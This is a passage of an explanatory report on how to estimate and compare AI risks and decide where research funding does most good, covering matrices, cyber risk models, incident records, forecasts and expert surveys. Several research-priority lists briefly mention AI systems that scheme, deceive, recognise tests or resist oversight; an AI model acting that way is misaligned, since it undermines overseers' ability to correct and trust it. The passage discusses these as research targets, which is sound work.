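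The main argument for measurability is that nobody can enforce a threshold without a way to measure it. If a rule required developers to stop when a model made people "too dependent", a developer could always say that its model hadn't reached that point. The EU's code therefore requires measurable tiers for the four specified risks, based at least partly on what a model can do. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

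The Astra case shows that a measurable threshold can change what a company does, even when the measurement is uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach led the company to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI could hardly have justified these measures by citing a threshold it could not test.

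But measurability doesn't guarantee enforcement. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. It also isn't always clear when a risk is measurable enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says safety benchmarks for risks such as the EU's specified four are still in development. OpenAI's public compliance document has tiers for three of those four risks but not for the fourth, harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory".

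The enforcement argument is sound for thresholds, but it doesn't justify ignoring a risk that has no threshold. A regulator could require developers to share usage data with independent researchers and to pay for a five-year study of how AI affects people's skills. It could check whether they had complied without anyone deciding how much loss of skill is too much. The EU's code already lists support for scientific studies of a model's effects as one way to monitor it after release, though companies can choose other methods.

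## Can the size of each risk be estimated?

Researchers can roughly estimate the size of AI risks that resemble familiar crimes, such as ransomware. Estimates for harms that nobody has yet experienced often differ by a factor of ten or more. But even very rough estimates can show which of two risks is larger if their sizes differ enough.

### A common small harm and a rare vast one

Suppose that a regulator compares two risks for the coming year. There is a 90% chance that criminals use AI to send fake invoices and steal $10 million. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid does $100 billion of damage. The expected harms are:

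- Fake invoices: 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million
- Grid attack: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The grid attack is the larger risk by a factor of 11, although in almost every year it will cost nothing.

The regulator can rank the two risks even though nobody could know that the chance of a grid attack is exactly one in 1,000. The risks are equal when that chance is $9 million / $100 billion, or about one in 11,000. If an expert puts the chance between one in 200 and one in 5,000, her estimate is uncertain by a factor of 25, but the grid attack is the larger risk anywhere in that range. If her range went down to one in 50,000, she couldn't say which risk was larger.

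### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of figures like these. It is a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other, and the colour of each cell sets the priority. Red comes first, then yellow, then green. This one has invented boundaries:

| Likelihood | Under $1 million | $1 million to $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
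| 5–50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 5% | Green | Green | Yellow |

The fake invoices are in a red cell and the grid attack is in a yellow one. An organisation that prioritised risks by colour would deal with the invoices first, even though the grid attack has 11 times the expected harm.

A single cell can also contain risks of very different sizes. A 4% chance of losing $900 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1.1 billion are both yellow, but the expected harm is $36 billion for the first and $1.1 million for the second.

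Better boundaries would fix these examples but not remove the problem. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains risk analyst Tony Cox's proof that matrices can put risks in the wrong order. Errors can become more common when likelihood and severity are correlated. If the correlation is negative, meaning worse harms tend to be less likely, a random ranking is better than the matrix.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose we measure likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and rate a risk "low" if both are under 0.5, "medium" if only one is over 0.5, and "high" if both are over 0.5.

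| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Risk B is four times as large as either of the others, but the matrix puts it last. Tossing a coin to compare B with A and B with C would get one of the two comparisons right on average, while the matrix gets both wrong. Frequency and severity are probably negatively correlated across AI risks overall, as they are in this example, since scams happen every day and disasters are rare.

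A matrix works better if each level on the likelihood and impact scales is the same multiple of the level below. An analyst can then compare expected harms by adding each risk's two levels, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The UK's National Risk Register has used likelihood levels that rise fivefold at each step, but its impact scale only ranks harms, so adding the levels wouldn't be valid. A matrix reliably ranks two risks when one is both much likelier and much worse than the other, but that ranking is clear without a matrix.

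### Breaking a harm into steps

An analyst can turn a threat model into a numerical estimate by giving each step a probability. Suppose the criminals who clone bank customers' voices make 2,000 attempts a year.

- The cloned voice is convincing in 80% of attempts.
- If it is convincing, the caller gets past the security questions 25% of the time.
- If he gets past them, the money leaves the account before anyone can stop it 50% of the time.
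- Each successful theft costs $20,000.

The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10%, so the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $4 million a year. The analyst can multiply the probabilities because each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

Now suppose that she is unsure about two of the steps. The chance of getting past the questions may be 10% or 40%, and the chance that the money gets away may be 30% or 70%. If all four combinations are equally likely, the results are:

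| Gets past the questions | Money gets away | Attempts that succeed | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2.4% | $1.0 million |
| 10% | 70% | 5.6% | $2.2 million |
| 40% | 30% | 9.6% | $3.8 million |
| 40% | 70% | 22.4% | $9.0 million |

The average is still $4 million, but the loss is below that in three of the four cases. When uncertain numbers are multiplied, most results are often fairly low, and a few high ones pull up the average. In a real model with more steps and a continuous range for each, a computer draws a random value for every step, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

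The table also assumes that the two uncertainties are independent. If banks with weak security questions are also slow to stop transfers, only the top and bottom rows can occur, and the average loss rises to about $5 million.

Some harms are hard to describe as a chain of steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces pathways to six kinds of catastrophe without giving them probabilities. Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a linear risk, in which a model has a dangerous capability, somebody releases a weapon, and many people die. Other risks grow through feedback loops. For example, a small disruption could bring down a tightly optimised global supply chain. Multiplying a fixed list of probabilities would be a poor way to estimate the chance of such a collapse.

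### Ransomware with and without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that also produced *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

Their most detailed example is about ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. They first estimated the harm in a world where AI gives the attackers no real help:

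| Quantity | Best estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups of about ten people | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of a successful attack | About $0.8 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million |

Most of the cost of an attack is the $650,000 the victim spends on recovery. The rest is the ransom, which averages $550,000. Only about 30% of victims pay it, so it adds an average of $165,000 per attack.

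Murray and colleagues checked these figures against the criminals' likely income. In their model, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. They think roughly 3,000 people carry out ransomware attacks. If all of them earned at the same rate, the total would be $600 million, fairly close to an outside estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. That makes the baseline believable, though it doesn't test each number separately.

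They then asked how the numbers would change if the criminals had AI that could solve security puzzles up to a given difficulty. Nine security experts answered for the ransomware scenario. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model that played five different experts. It also answered for the ransomware scenario, with these results:

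| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, with late-2025 AI | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year, with late-2025 AI | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, with late-2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Annual harm, with late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Annual harm, with AI that solves the hardest puzzles | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

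The estimates of harm with late-2025 AI ($103 million) and without AI ($102 million) were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The first is the most likely value in a very lopsided distribution, whose average is much higher, while the second comes from multiplying best guesses together. The last row is probably more relevant now, since the World Internet Conference reports that newer models have become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

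With late-2025 AI, the high estimate of annual harm is about 200 times the low one. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the harm were much higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

Late-2025 AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline, so they left out some of the most expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but say that the results can help to set priorities among risks. That claim seems too strong for comparisons between scenarios, because their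 order can change with the width of the language model's ranges, which has nothing to do with crime.

The models are better for identifying where an attack is likely to fail than for estimating total harm. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, criminals without AI have more trouble gaining extra permissions on a computer than moving from one computer to the next. With late-2025 AI, the experts expected moving between computers to be harder. A company could use this to decide which defence to strengthen, even if the estimate of total harm were wrong by a factor of ten.

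SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. The first systematic estimate of reactor risk in the United States, published in 1975, met heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it four years later. But it had identified seemingly minor events as the main contributors to the risk, and events of that kind led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't show that their estimates of total risk are reliable.

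Those totals are uncertain for several reasons. SaferAI hasn't yet tested its models against real incidents. The models assume that companies don't improve their defences as attackers get better AI. They also use experts' estimates of averages, and people find it hard to allow for very rare, very expensive attacks in such estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that data on these attacks are scarce, partly because many victims don't publish their data.

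The risk from new kinds of attack is even harder to estimate. If nobody has ever tried a particular attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The analyst has to guess how many people will try the attack once AI makes it possible.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that compares the harm from each type of attack with and without AI, which Vasco Grilo found the expert survey did not do. For cyberattacks, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and adds illustrative assumptions about how much AI would help attackers. For biological weapons, it concludes that there is too little evidence to support any number. Scenario models therefore can't yet show which of these two risks is larger, though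 both are priorities for lawmakers and AI companies.

### Risks that raise other risks

Competition between AI developers causes harm mostly by making other risks worse. For example, Anterola and colleagues describe how a company that adopts weaker conditions for triggering safeguards can put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $100 billion of damage. It has a 1% chance of happening if developers take their time over safety, and a 3% chance if they race. They are racing, so the expected harm is $3 billion. Ending the race would reduce it by $2 billion, and making the attack impossible would reduce it by $3 billion.

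An analyst who lists attacks at $3 billion and competition at $2 billion, then adds them, would therefore count $2 billion of harm twice and get a total of $5 billion instead of $3 billion. Her table would also misleadingly rank attacks above competition, even though competition is responsible for two thirds of the expected harm from attacks. If competition also made accidents and fraud more likely, ending it could do more good than preventing attacks, accidents or fraud alone.

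To avoid this, she could keep one list of final harms, such as deaths and financial losses, with each event counted once, and another of causes, such as competition or poor regulation, with an estimate of how much each cause changes the probabilities of those harms. She could then add up only the first list. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy already lists risks and sources of risk separately, though without numbers.

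An analyst sometimes needs to divide a joint effect between its causes. Suppose that AI doubles the number of attacks and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so that the harm triples. Murray and colleagues divide such increases with Shapley values, which share credit among contributors. For a product, this amounts to comparing logarithms. The number of attacks gets log 2 / log 3 = 63% of the credit, and the success rate gets log 1.5 / log 3 = 37%. Their nine scenarios also included the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and none of the four factors was consistently the most important.

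Even carefully chosen scenarios can overlap. One of the nine covers criminals who steal and sell passwords. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses a password to attack a company, so Murray and colleagues include a rough estimate of that harm too. They concede that this doesn't fit well with dividing cyber risk into separate parts.

Dependence also causes trouble for an organisation that ranks safety measures and funds them in order until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems* (Cox, 2009) shows that this can miss the best combination when the benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose a regulator can afford two of three measures, and there is a 50% chance that the main danger next year is criminals and a 50% chance that it is accidents.

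| Measure | Harm prevented if criminals are the main danger | Harm prevented if accidents are | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 0 | $50 million |
| B | $90 million | 0 | $45 million |
| C | 0 | $80 million | $40 million |

The ranking favours A and B, which together prevent either $190 million of harm or none, with an average of $95 million. A and C prevent $90 million on average, but never less than $80 million. A cautious regulator could reasonably prefer A and C, but no method of scoring each measure separately would lead her to that choice.

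### What incident records count

Risk models depend on assumptions about what criminals and AI systems will do, while incident records cover events that people say have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms involving AI, mostly from news articles. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort them into the domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

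The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, which uses an earlier version of the tracker, classifies 35% of incidents under malicious actors and 22% under AI system failures and limitations. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which made up more than a quarter of all incidents in the tracker at the time. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025.

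The tracker has since grown to 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a paper from September, cover 1,498. The MIT AI Risk Repository still lists malicious actors first and system failures second, and fraud and manipulation make up the vast majority of the malicious incidents. Scams were also the largest category in the AI Incident Database (2026) report on new incidents from February to April.

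This order is quite different from the one in the literature. Only 37% of taxonomies mention fraud and targeted manipulation, which puts that subdomain in the middle of the 24.

But incident counts also depend on who is counting. On the AI Incident Database's own page for the MIT categories, lack of capability or robustness comes first with 253 incidents and fraud second with 193. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none of the taxonomies on the database's site covers all of its incidents. The missing incidents could explain the difference, particularly if many of them are recent. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, fraud's share of incidents has risen every year since 2022, while the share for lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021.

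The number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm, since a $500 scam and a $50 million scam each count once. The tracker also has severity ratings for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. However, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* treats these ratings as ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount, so adding them up wouldn't give the total harm.

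The larger problem is that an incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, a journalist writes about it, and a reader submits the article. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. A fake video of a celebrity easily meets all these conditions, but a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

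Suppose one in ten fake-video scams gets into the database but only one in 1,000 wrongful rejections does. If the database contains 300 scams and 30 rejections, the true numbers are 3,000 scams and 30,000 rejections, so rejections are more common even though the database contains more scams.

Media attention affects trends too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference, which warns that more records don't necessarily mean more incidents. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. People can therefore use the monitor to argue that AI is becoming more or less harmful, depending on whether they cite the total or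 the share.

Incident records are most useful as a minimum estimate of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicate entries probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. The true figure may be far higher. In 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI, about one thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. The larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on defence, which explains part of the gap.

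For harms that haven't happened yet, incident records give a lower bound of zero on the probability and a very loose upper bound. Suppose that AI has caused no pandemic in ten years of records. If the annual probability were p, the chance of ten years without one would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance is about 5% when p is 26%, so at the usual 5% threshold, the records rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%. The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same in all ten years, although AI became far more capable during them. The records are therefore not evidence that AI-assisted pandemics are less of a threat than scams.

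### Asking forecasters

Another option is to skip the model and ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter named Fabien argued for this because if experts agree on each small step but disagree about the total, the model's output doesn't reflect their uncertainty. An expert who estimates the total can also allow for things the model leaves out, such as more criminals joining in when attacks become profitable, or companies spending more on defence when losses rise.

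SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. A single total also doesn't show which step to fix. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare the results, but hasn't had the time or money. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear which approach is more accurate.

The best-known attempt to forecast AI catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their median probabilities for events by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years:

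| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so the tournament didn't settle how large the risk is. But both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They disagreed on the order for catastrophes, where the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and the experts put AI first.

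Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, and people who forecast well a year or two ahead may be less accurate over that span. The participants also made shorter-term predictions, including when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, but it happened in July 2025. People who underestimate AI's progress may also underestimate its dangers, although faster progress could also help those defending against them.

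The tournament compared AI with other threats to humanity, so it can't show how AI-assisted fraud ranks against overreliance or loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about separate AI risks, but a mostly different group of experts rated each one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks several hundred experts for new forecasts every month. Its first results, from November 2025, were mainly about the speed of progress and adoption, such as how much electricity AI will use by 2030. A scenario model can use forecasts like these. For example, if there is a 25% chance of very fast progress, and a disaster has a 4% chance with very fast progress and a 1% chance otherwise, its overall probability is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.75%. The panel can test the 25% within a few years, but the 4% and the 1% would still be guesses.

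## Where would additional work do the most good?

The next researcher or grant may do more good on a smaller risk than on the largest one. Suppose AI-assisted fraud does $10 billion of harm a year and faulty hospital software does $1 billion. If another $1 million of research would reduce the harm from fraud by 0.01% or the harm from the software by 1%, spending it on fraud would prevent $1 million of harm a year, and spending it on the software would prevent $10 million.

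As Saeri and colleagues note, the ISO 31000 standard advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and divide their effort in proportion to it. Under this rule, fraud would get ten times as much money as hospital software, regardless of how much the money would reduce each risk.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to compare the value of additional work on different problems is to split it into three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers organisation for people who want to do good, defines them so that they can be multiplied:

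- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / additional person or dollar

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per additional person or dollar. Neglectedness here means only that a problem gets few resources. Whether more resources would do much good depends on the other two factors.

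Suppose that cloned voices cost bank customers $1 billion a year, that 200 researchers work on the problem, and that a 1% increase in researchers would solve 0.1% of it. Solving 1% of the problem would save $10 million a year. One more researcher is a 0.5% increase, so adding one would save $10 million × 0.1 × 0.5 = $500,000 a year.

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. 80,000 Hours defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. Ageing shows why tractability matters. It causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes try to prevent it directly, but many scientists think it is extremely hard to prevent.

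Paper counts have a proper use in estimating neglectedness, because they are a rough measure of the work already done. If a risk has 400 papers, one more is an increase of 0.25%. If it has ten, one more is an increase of 10%. The value of the next paper is therefore proportional to

importance × tractability / existing papers.

### Why returns diminish

This formula is true by definition if an analyst measures tractability for a field at its current size. In practice, she will probably judge how hard the field is and give it the same score whether it has ten papers or 1,000. That works if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the work does the same amount of good.

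Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that in most fields with many separate problems, each tenfold increase in total work does roughly the same amount of good. For example, a field might have 15 equally valuable problems to solve, of which five take one paper each, five take ten papers each and five take 100. If researchers start with the easiest problems, the first five papers solve five problems, the next 50 solve another five, and the next 500 solve the last five. Each roughly tenfold increase in the total number of papers therefore solves five more problems.

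In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt lists the assumptions behind this result. The problems must vary enormously in difficulty, the hard ones must not be systematically more or less valuable than the easy ones, and no single discovery can matter far more than all the others. Researchers don't need to know which problems are easiest. He modelled a field in which researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the one before. When the total work grew from 200 units to 1,000, the value of one more unit fell to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

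Some evidence from real research supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the resources they use grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown at a steady rate despite exponentially growing resources, though there may be other reasons for that. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but faster growth in new ones, in line with the square root of the work done. Many areas of AI risk research are new, so the logarithmic formula may understate the value of more work in them.

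### Three risks compared

The scores in this example are invented, and only the ratios between them matter:

| Risk | Importance | Tractability | Existing papers | Share of papers | Value of the next paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 400 | 97.1% | 0.025 |
| B | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.4% | 0.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

The next paper on B is worth four times as much as the next paper on A, even though A is twice as important and five times as tractable, because A already has 40 times as many papers. C has the smallest share, but its next paper is worth the least because the risk hardly matters. Choosing by importance alone (A) or by smallest share alone (C) would therefore miss the best choice, B.

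B's advantage shrinks as people write more papers on it. Once it has 40 papers, the next one is worth 0.025, the same as for A. A funder who could pay for 100 papers should give the first 30 to B, then split the other 70, with about 64 going to A and six to B. A would then have ten times as many papers as B, because its importance multiplied by its tractability is ten times as large.

If returns are logarithmic, the total work on a set of risks should be divided in proportion to each risk's importance × tractability. The ISO 31000 rule would give the same answer if every risk were equally tractable and the rule were applied to everyone's work combined. It can mislead a single organisation that applies it to its own budget, because others may already have done most of the useful work on the largest risk.

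The fourfold difference between A and B is also small for this framework, since 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by a factor of about 100. If returns instead followed the square root of the number of papers, A would rank ahead of B on the same scores, with 10 × 1 / √400 = 0.5 against 5 × 0.2 / √10 = 0.32.

### Fields that are too small

A field can be so small that one more paper achieves almost nothing. *A cause can be too neglected*, a 2020 post about little-known animal welfare problems, describes the difficulties of starting from scratch. Newcomers have no experts to learn from, may have to found an organisation, and have to interest funders who have never heard of the problem.

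Donny Feng argues that returns in most real fields follow an S-shaped curve. Early work achieves little, then each additional unit of work does more than the last, and eventually returns diminish. He thinks diminishing returns apply from the start only when the benefits of each piece of work are separate, as with bed nets against malaria.

Solar energy, one of his examples of rising returns, is weaker evidence than it seems, because solar panels can keep getting cheaper even while returns diminish. Solar attracts enormous investment and still becomes cheaper as people build more of it. But Cotton-Barratt points out that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, as logarithmic returns would predict. Each further fall in cost therefore takes twice as much production as the last.

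Feng's point about large upfront costs is more relevant to AI risks. Suppose a long-term study of how AI affects people's skills costs $4 million before it produces anything useful, and each further $1 million prevents $10 million of harm. Fraud research already has the data and the experts, so suppose each $1 million spent there prevents $3 million of harm from the start.

| Grant | Harm prevented by the skills study | Harm prevented by fraud research |
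|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | $3 million |
| $10 million | $60 million | $30 million |

A funder with $1 million should fund work on fraud, and one with $10 million should fund the skills study. The two options are equally good at about $5.7 million. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* therefore suggests calculating neglectedness for the funder's actual grant size instead of for one additional dollar.

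### Work that the count misses

Risk B has ten published papers. If companies had also done the equivalent of 90 unpublished papers, the next paper on B would be worth 5 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.01, less than half as much as the next paper on A. Thirty would be enough to remove B's advantage. Delaney and colleagues found that AI companies have several reasons to keep safety research private, so this could easily happen with a risk such as biological weapons.

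Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 843 papers on bias in automated decisions and 21 on the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If those were all the relevant work, and importance × tractability were the same for both risks, the next paper on weapons would do 40 times as much good as the next paper on bias. If there were also unpublished work on weapons equivalent to 400 papers, the next paper on weapons would do only twice as much good.

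People also reduce risks without meaning to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of biomedical researchers who help prevent ageing while studying other things. It counts only deliberate work when it scores neglectedness, then lowers the problem's tractability score if most of the progress comes from elsewhere. Interpretability papers that happen to help prevent deception by AI systems are a similar case.

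The importance score and the paper count have to refer to the same problem. If someone splits risk B into two equal halves, each with an importance of 2.5 and five papers, the next paper on either half is worth 2.5 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.1, as before. This makes the ratio more robust than category shares, which fall whenever someone splits a category. But if an advocate for one half uses its five papers and the importance of the whole risk, she gets 5 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.2, twice the correct value. Comparing the harm from all AI-assisted weapons with the number of papers on biological weapons alone would be the same mistake.

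### Research that could change a decision

Research can be valuable without reducing a risk directly, because people may use the result to decide what to fund. Economists call this the value of information.

Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two programmes. A fraud programme will prevent $30 million of harm. A training programme will prevent $100 million if the skills people lose by relying on AI are hard to recover, but nothing if people relearn them quickly. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the skills are hard to recover, so the training programme prevents $20 million on average, and she chooses the fraud programme.

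Now suppose that a study could tell her for certain whether the skills are hard to recover. There is a 20% chance that she would switch to training and prevent $100 million of harm, and an 80% chance that she would stay with fraud and prevent $30 million. The average is

0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $30 million = $44 million.

That is $14 million more than she would achieve without the study. If the study gave the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever answer was true, it would add $6.4 million.

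The study has no value for this decision if its result can't change what she does. If the fraud programme prevented $120 million of harm, she would choose it whatever the study found. The study would also lose value if its result came after she had spent the money.

80,000 Hours favors exploring new problems because one that nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. A first study can therefore be worth funding even if it solves none of the problem. Research on AI welfare might qualify, for example, if companies would treat their models differently depending on the result. The number of papers on a risk is only a rough guide to where more work would help, because a risk with hundreds of papers may still have an unanswered question on which a large decision depends.

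### What experts would fund

Another approach is to ask researchers which work is most promising. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Each expert rated the areas that she knew about, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
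- Tractability: about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise". These are the top five areas and two that scored well only on importance:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
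| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger and longer programmes for areas like the last two, where $10 million may be too little to achieve much. A funder who looked only at the promise scores would miss this option.

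The survey doesn't rate neglectedness, but a separate rating is unnecessary because the tractability question is about a fixed $10 million rather than a percentage increase in funding. Experts should therefore already give a lower rating to a field where others have done the easy work. Dividing the promise scores by the number of papers would count that work twice.

Some highly rated areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and controlling untrustworthy models, have very few papers at the main conferences. But the survey's top 15 also includes testing and applying interpretability methods, even though interpretability is the largest safety topic at those conferences. Experts evidently think a crowded field can still have valuable work left.

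The exact order of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in each area, and they acknowledge that the experts may have favoured their own fields.

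Like the severity scale in the Delphi study, this scale doesn't capture large differences. An area could get a 5 for preventing either an accident that kills 200 people or a pandemic. The top area scores only 25% higher than the 15th, but the difference in their value could be far larger.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, present priorities without scores. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries commented on drafts in writing and at a meeting in May 2026, and the final text keeps the points on which they broadly agreed. It identifies three priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

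- preventing misuse and helping society to cope with it, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material
- making models safer when anyone can download and modify them
- testing and controlling AI systems that can recognise tests or resist oversight

Both exercises favour better tests for weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because many of the participants already work on AI safety and read the same research. The Singapore document also lists priorities for mental health, including real-world trials of how AI affects users. Few papers at the major conferences cover mental health, so here the low paper count and the expert advice both suggest that more work is needed.

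The value of additional work depends on the kind of work as well as the risk. Casper and Mindermann say that the science on child safety is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. The harm is severe, but another paper on how to detect abuse images may do less good than getting companies to use the detectors that exist.

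A consensus document can list dozens of worthwhile projects without showing which ones a funder should drop if she can't afford them all. It may also leave out an unusual idea that half the experts consider excellent and half consider useless, even if finding out who is right is worth a small grant.

### Objections to the framework

In *Against neglectedness*, a critic of 80,000 Hours points out that the formula fails for a problem nobody has worked on, because calculating the percentage increase from the first dollar means dividing by zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for broad problems, but for a narrow, new problem it is better to estimate directly what a grant of a particular size would achieve.

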